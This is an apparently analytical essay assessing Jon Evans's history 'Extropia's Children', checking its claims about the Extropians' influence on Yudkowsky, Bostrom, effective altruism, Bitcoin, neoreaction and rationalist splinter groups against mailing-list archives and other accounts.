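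This refutes the idea that longtermism arrived from outside in the late 2010s, but it doesn't show that the concern for poverty was bait. Gleiberman quotes MacAskill, who observed in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often persuaded by the arguments about extinction once they heard them. She sees a recruitment funnel, and there certainly was one, because the movement's organisers used that model themselves. But people who find an argument convincing also expect it to convince others, and are pleased when it does. Gleiberman did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than they were on their forums. Her documents are therefore better evidence of what the leaders believed than of whether they meant to mislead anyone.

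Her evidence is also stronger for Oxford than for GiveWell, which began separately.

Gleiberman's paper matters to Evans's history mainly because her evidence points to another route from the Extropians, besides the one through Yudkowsky and the rationalists. This second route runs through Bostrom and his institute in Oxford to Ord and Giving What We Can. Ord was working with Bostrom five years before LessWrong existed.

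## Where the accounts disagree and what the record shows

Evans, Gebru, Torres and Gleiberman all make claims about who influenced whom in the 1990s and 2000s. Readers can check many of these claims because the people involved did much of their arguing on public mailing lists, and some of them kept the messages.

### Evans's sources and the archives

Evans's descriptions of his chapters mention no interviews. The best testimony about what he read comes from CinnasVerses, the hostile poster who credits him with reading through Yudkowsky's early messages. CinnasVerses also complains that Evans "loves chatbot-summaries" and says he can skim a scientific paper in five minutes. These complaints are a reason to check Evans's quotations, which is fairly easy in this case.

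Wei Dai, who proposed b-money, hosts an index of the original Extropians' list. It covers about 130,000 messages written by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, on topics ranging from Mars to morality. After technical trouble, the list moved to a new platform, where a second archive begins about a year and a half after the first ends. A programmer who found Dai's index hard to navigate built a new interface with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and announced it in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The interface now includes both archives, about 256,000 messages. Dai's site also hosts the SL4 archive.

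A dated message is good evidence that somebody held an opinion on a certain day and that other members could read it, but much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The archives also leave out private emails, conferences and parties. They hold so many messages that a historian looking for a forerunner of almost any later idea will probably find one.

Former members' memories fill some of the gaps. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) summarises an essay by someone who administered the list in 1996 and was a director of the Extropy Institute from 2001 to 2004. The essay traces much the same lineage as Evans and refers readers to Dai's archive. But its writer also presents their own philosophy as a continuation of Extropianism, which gives them a reason to make the list look important.

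### The Extropians and MIRI

Yudkowsky was on the Extropians' mailing list before he co-founded MIRI, but it is harder to say what he got from the other Extropians.

Yudkowsky may not have got his subject from the Extropians. In *The ways of child prodigies*, a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2005) recalled being "catapulted into my present existence" when he picked a book by Vernor Vinge off a library shelf at random. If he found the book before the Extropians' list, they gave him people to argue with about something he already cared about. But he was writing years later and didn't say when he visited the library.

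The message also helps correct the picture of a "teenage supergenius" in Evans's first chapter. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always disliked being called a "young genius", because it meant people were impressed by his age and not by his work. At about 13 he thought he had disproved Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that some infinities are larger than others. He found the flaw a week later and started looking for another disproof, but stopped when he realised he was on his way to becoming a crank.

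A message that Bostrom sent to the list on 6 December 1998 shows how hard it is to establish who influenced whom. Yudkowsky, then 19, had argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, which makes sense only if a very intelligent machine would tend to choose well. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. This was an early version of what he later called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The thesis is now one of the main premises of the argument that AI could kill everyone, an argument that Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to spread.

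It is unclear whether Bostrom changed Yudkowsky's mind about alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. Bostrom explained the problem in a 1998 message, but Yudkowsky still co-founded an institute to build superintelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky has written that he realised in 2001 that alignment might be necessary. He told the institute's main financial supporter, who had been paying for it to charge straight ahead on making AI more capable. He doesn't mention Bostrom in that account, and he had spent the more than two years since the message reading and arguing with many other people. Bostrom may have planted the idea, or Yudkowsky may have rejected it in 1998 and later worked it out for himself.

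In one exchange in the same thread, neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was obviously teaching the other. About 150,000 people die every day, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to cure ageing has a reason to hurry. Bostrom answered that these deaths had to be weighed against the number of beings who might ever live, an argument he developed five years later in his paper "Astronomical Waste". Yudkowsky said that after billions of years of waiting, the probability of success mattered more than a delay of a few hundred years.

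This argument is strong for those who accept its premises. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. If ten trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, 55 million is about one 180,000th of them, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than one in 180,000. Both men were thinking along these lines in 1998, before either had an institute.

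Bostrom and Yudkowsky most likely learned from each other, though some of Yudkowsky's admirers regard Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's ideas with Oxford's name attached. The 1998 message is evidence against that view, at least for the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom's chapter on how fast an AI might improve itself uses terms and arguments that Yudkowsky had already used in a debate with Hanson.

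The participants' own memories don't always settle a disagreement. In January 2026, Yudkowsky held an online debate with More, the futurist Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, all four veterans of the list. They discussed the origin of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes people apart for their atoms. Bostrom made the example famous, but according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have thought of it first.

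Much of the debate resembled the 1998 thread. More said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could save them. Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. Vita-More told the others that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned".

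The Extropians directly influenced the questions MIRI asked, but had much less influence on its answers. Yudkowsky reached his present view by rejecting the optimism he had once shared with most of the Extropians' mailing list. Not all of his own followers gave up that optimism. One reader who joined SL4 in about 2003 remembers plenty of members insisting that any AI would automatically be friendly.

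The former list administrator's career suggests another connection between the Extropians and DeepMind, one that did not go through MIRI. From 2001 to 2003 they worked at a2i2, an AI company, with Peter Voss, who introduced the 2026 debate, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The shared workplace is evidence only that Legg knew Extropians, but he knew at least one of them long before DeepMind existed.

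### Bitcoin's rival parents

Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, the three men people most often suspect of being Satoshi Nakamoto, all took part in the Extropians' discussions. *Digital Cash*, a history of the idea of electronic money, describes how some Extropians decided in the early 1990s that electronic money was a critical technology and that the cryptographer David Chaum was furthest ahead in developing it. Szabo moved to Amsterdam to work for Chaum's company, DigiCash, and Finney tried to get more Extropians involved.

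Szabo also spoke at the Extropians' fifth conference, in 2001, about smart contracts, which are agreements carried out automatically, without a court or a bank. His example was the key to a car bought on credit, which would work only if the buyer had kept up the monthly payments. CryptoCoinsNews, which published Prisco's 2014 article, calls such ideas "clear precursors" of Ethereum, a later system that records payments and also runs programs.

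The cypherpunk movement is also credited with producing Bitcoin. *Resistance Money*, a philosophical book about Bitcoin, calls it "perhaps the most important cypherpunk creation" and lists it alongside the encryption program PGP, the file-sharing system BitTorrent and WikiLeaks. Aaron van Wirdum, however, wrote in Bitcoin Magazine in May 2022 that Bitcoin's forefathers were Extropians "before they were cypherpunks". He may be right about the order, but people don't necessarily get their most important ideas from the first group they join. Even Prisco, who was arguing for the Extropians, conceded that the technical discussion went further on a separate cryptography list.

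The technology itself owes more to professional cryptographers than to either group. Gwern, in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better*, lists the inventions that Nakamoto put together:

- Hash trees, from 1979, condense a large set of records into one short code, so that any change to the records is easy to detect.
- Public-key cryptography, which Gwern dates to 1980, lets the owner of a coin sign a payment that nobody else could have signed.
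- Cryptographic timestamps, from 1991, prove that a record existed by a certain time.
- Proof of work, from 1992–93, forces a computer to do a costly calculation before others will accept its message. Its inventors wanted to deter junk email. In Bitcoin it makes rewriting the history of payments too expensive.

Gwern's list also includes Bit Gold, a currency Szabo designed in 1998, which has the clearest connection to the Extropians of anything on the list. All the parts of Bitcoin were available by 2001, and "all that was lacking was a Satoshi".

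The record shows shared members and a shared ambition, and makes it likely that the Extropians encouraged Finney and Szabo to pursue digital money. The case that they directly influenced Nakamoto is strong if he was Finney, Szabo or Dai. If he was somebody else, the best evidence for it is his citation of Dai's b-money.

### LessWrong and neoreaction

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, was neoreaction's main theorist. *Neoreactionary movement*, an article from a wiki critical of the movement, dates his manifesto to April 2007. Yudkowsky didn't open LessWrong until early 2009, so Yarvin can't have got his ideas there. He could have read Yudkowsky earlier on Overcoming Bias, but the EA Forum's history dates that blog to November 2006, only five months before the manifesto. The libertarian blogger Arnold Kling gave the movement its name in July 2010.

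LessWrong could still have supplied readers and recruits. In the community's 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or about 0.9 per cent, identified as neoreactionary. One commenter on the site had put the total at "like ten". People chose whether to answer the survey, and some may not have wanted to admit to the label, but the result supports Evans's description of the group as "tiny".

A group that is tiny on LessWrong can still be a significant part of neoreaction. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the whole movement was "a few hundred very online people". If he is right, 28 people would be about a tenth of it. Alexander has a reason to play the movement down, because he believes that the press exaggerated it and that readers then harassed bloggers who opposed it. He calls it "stillborn" and argues that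 it was wrong about where conservatism was going, since neoreactionaries wanted rule by a competent elite.

The journalist Corey Pein has proposed that neoreaction came instead from the libertarianism of Silicon Valley figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. On his account, neoreaction resembles the Extropians because both came out of the same political culture, and LessWrong was a place where some neoreactionaries happened to meet. The dates fit this account better than the claim that neoreaction grew out of LessWrong. The two groups shared some members, but the survey is not evidence that Yudkowsky's essays turned anyone into a monarchist.

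### Rationalists and the splinter groups

A reader who recommended the series in the online discussion *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* said that its second chapter covers Ziz. Evans had collected all his chapters and updates by June 2023, so he wrote about Ziz at least a year and a half before the shooting that made the group national news.

That shooting took place in January 2025, when a US Border Patrol agent died after stopping a car in Vermont. In August 2025, federal prosecutors announced they would seek the death penalty for the person they accused of murdering him. Prosecutors in California had brought separate charges over a 2022 attack on a landlord and his killing in January 2025. Police in Maryland had arrested Ziz in February, and Ziz faced trespassing and weapons charges there. Juries can decide whether the defendants committed these crimes without deciding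 whether rationalist ideas had anything to do with them.

Brennan's 2025 article for Asterisk focuses on the ideas, starting with the Sequences, which encouraged readers to believe that they could learn to think much better than other people and help decide humanity's future. Some newcomers wanted this badly and were disappointed to find mostly people talking about blog posts. A leader who claimed to have the real method could then easily recruit them. The groups that went wrong tended to cut members off from outside friends and jobs, and members spent long hours analysing one another's minds. They also followed strange arguments into strange actions, where most people would have concluded that the argument contained a mistake.

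This is a plausible account of how the groups recruited and kept their members, and Brennan's ten interviewees were in a position to know. It can't show whether rationalists produce more such groups than, say, yoga schools or political parties do, because Brennan set out to study groups that had failed. The accounts of individual groups also vary in quality. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris reviews a long history of Leverage Research by the writer Lydia Laurenson. He found important new information in it, but thought she largely accepted Leverage's view of its own importance. He also objected that she had taken a large grant before publishing the history herself.

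Commenters discussing the Vermont shooting disagreed about how much the rationalists were to blame. One said the rationalists' way of talking seemed "almost like it's engineered to make you go insane". Another replied that most LessWrong users were ordinary, clever people interested in the topics, and that Ziz had never been "a pillar of the community" and had soon turned against it. Both could be right, since a community can attract vulnerable people and harm a few of them while being harmless to nearly everyone else.

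These groups recruited from the rationalist community and used its ideas, while any link to the Extropians is indirect, through Yudkowsky's essays. When the journalist Max Read explained the Zizians in 2025, he gave LessWrong, MIRI and the Harry Potter story as background.

### How readers received the series

Most of the surviving reactions are comments on small forums, which show only what a few people thought. The most detailed come from people who already disliked the rationalists. One of them found the series interesting, "at least what I could get through before giving up", but "clearly written by someone with a strong silicon valley worldview", and was also put off by the AI-generated pictures at the top of the chapters. Another called the story of the young Yudkowsky's hubris "a proper Tragedy".

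These readers wanted a harsher book, and their complaint about Evans's worldview is partly that he took his subjects seriously. The complaint still has some force, because a writer who shares his subjects' assumptions may not notice that those assumptions need explaining. CinnasVerses makes a similar criticism by pointing to Evans's jobs at Metaculus and Meta, though the Meta job came after the series.

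The rationalists seem to have said less about the series. The commenter who defended LessWrong after the Vermont shooting was answering other commenters, not Evans.

Evans has continued to speak about the subject, appearing at Stanford University on 21 January 2026 with Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist whose book *More Everything Forever* criticises Silicon Valley's plans for the future. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Adam Becker & Jon Evans* (2026), described the event as a discussion of who is predicting "AI doom, AI boom, or AI as normal technology" and what motivates them. It described Evans as the author of *Exadelic* and of his newsletter, and didn't mention "Extropia's Children".

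*The Last Invention*, a 2025 podcast about AI, tells a story similar to Evans's. The similarity isn't evidence that its makers had read him, because the archives are public, many of the Extropians still give interviews, and Prisco and van Wirdum had both published their versions of the Bitcoin story by the end of May 2022.
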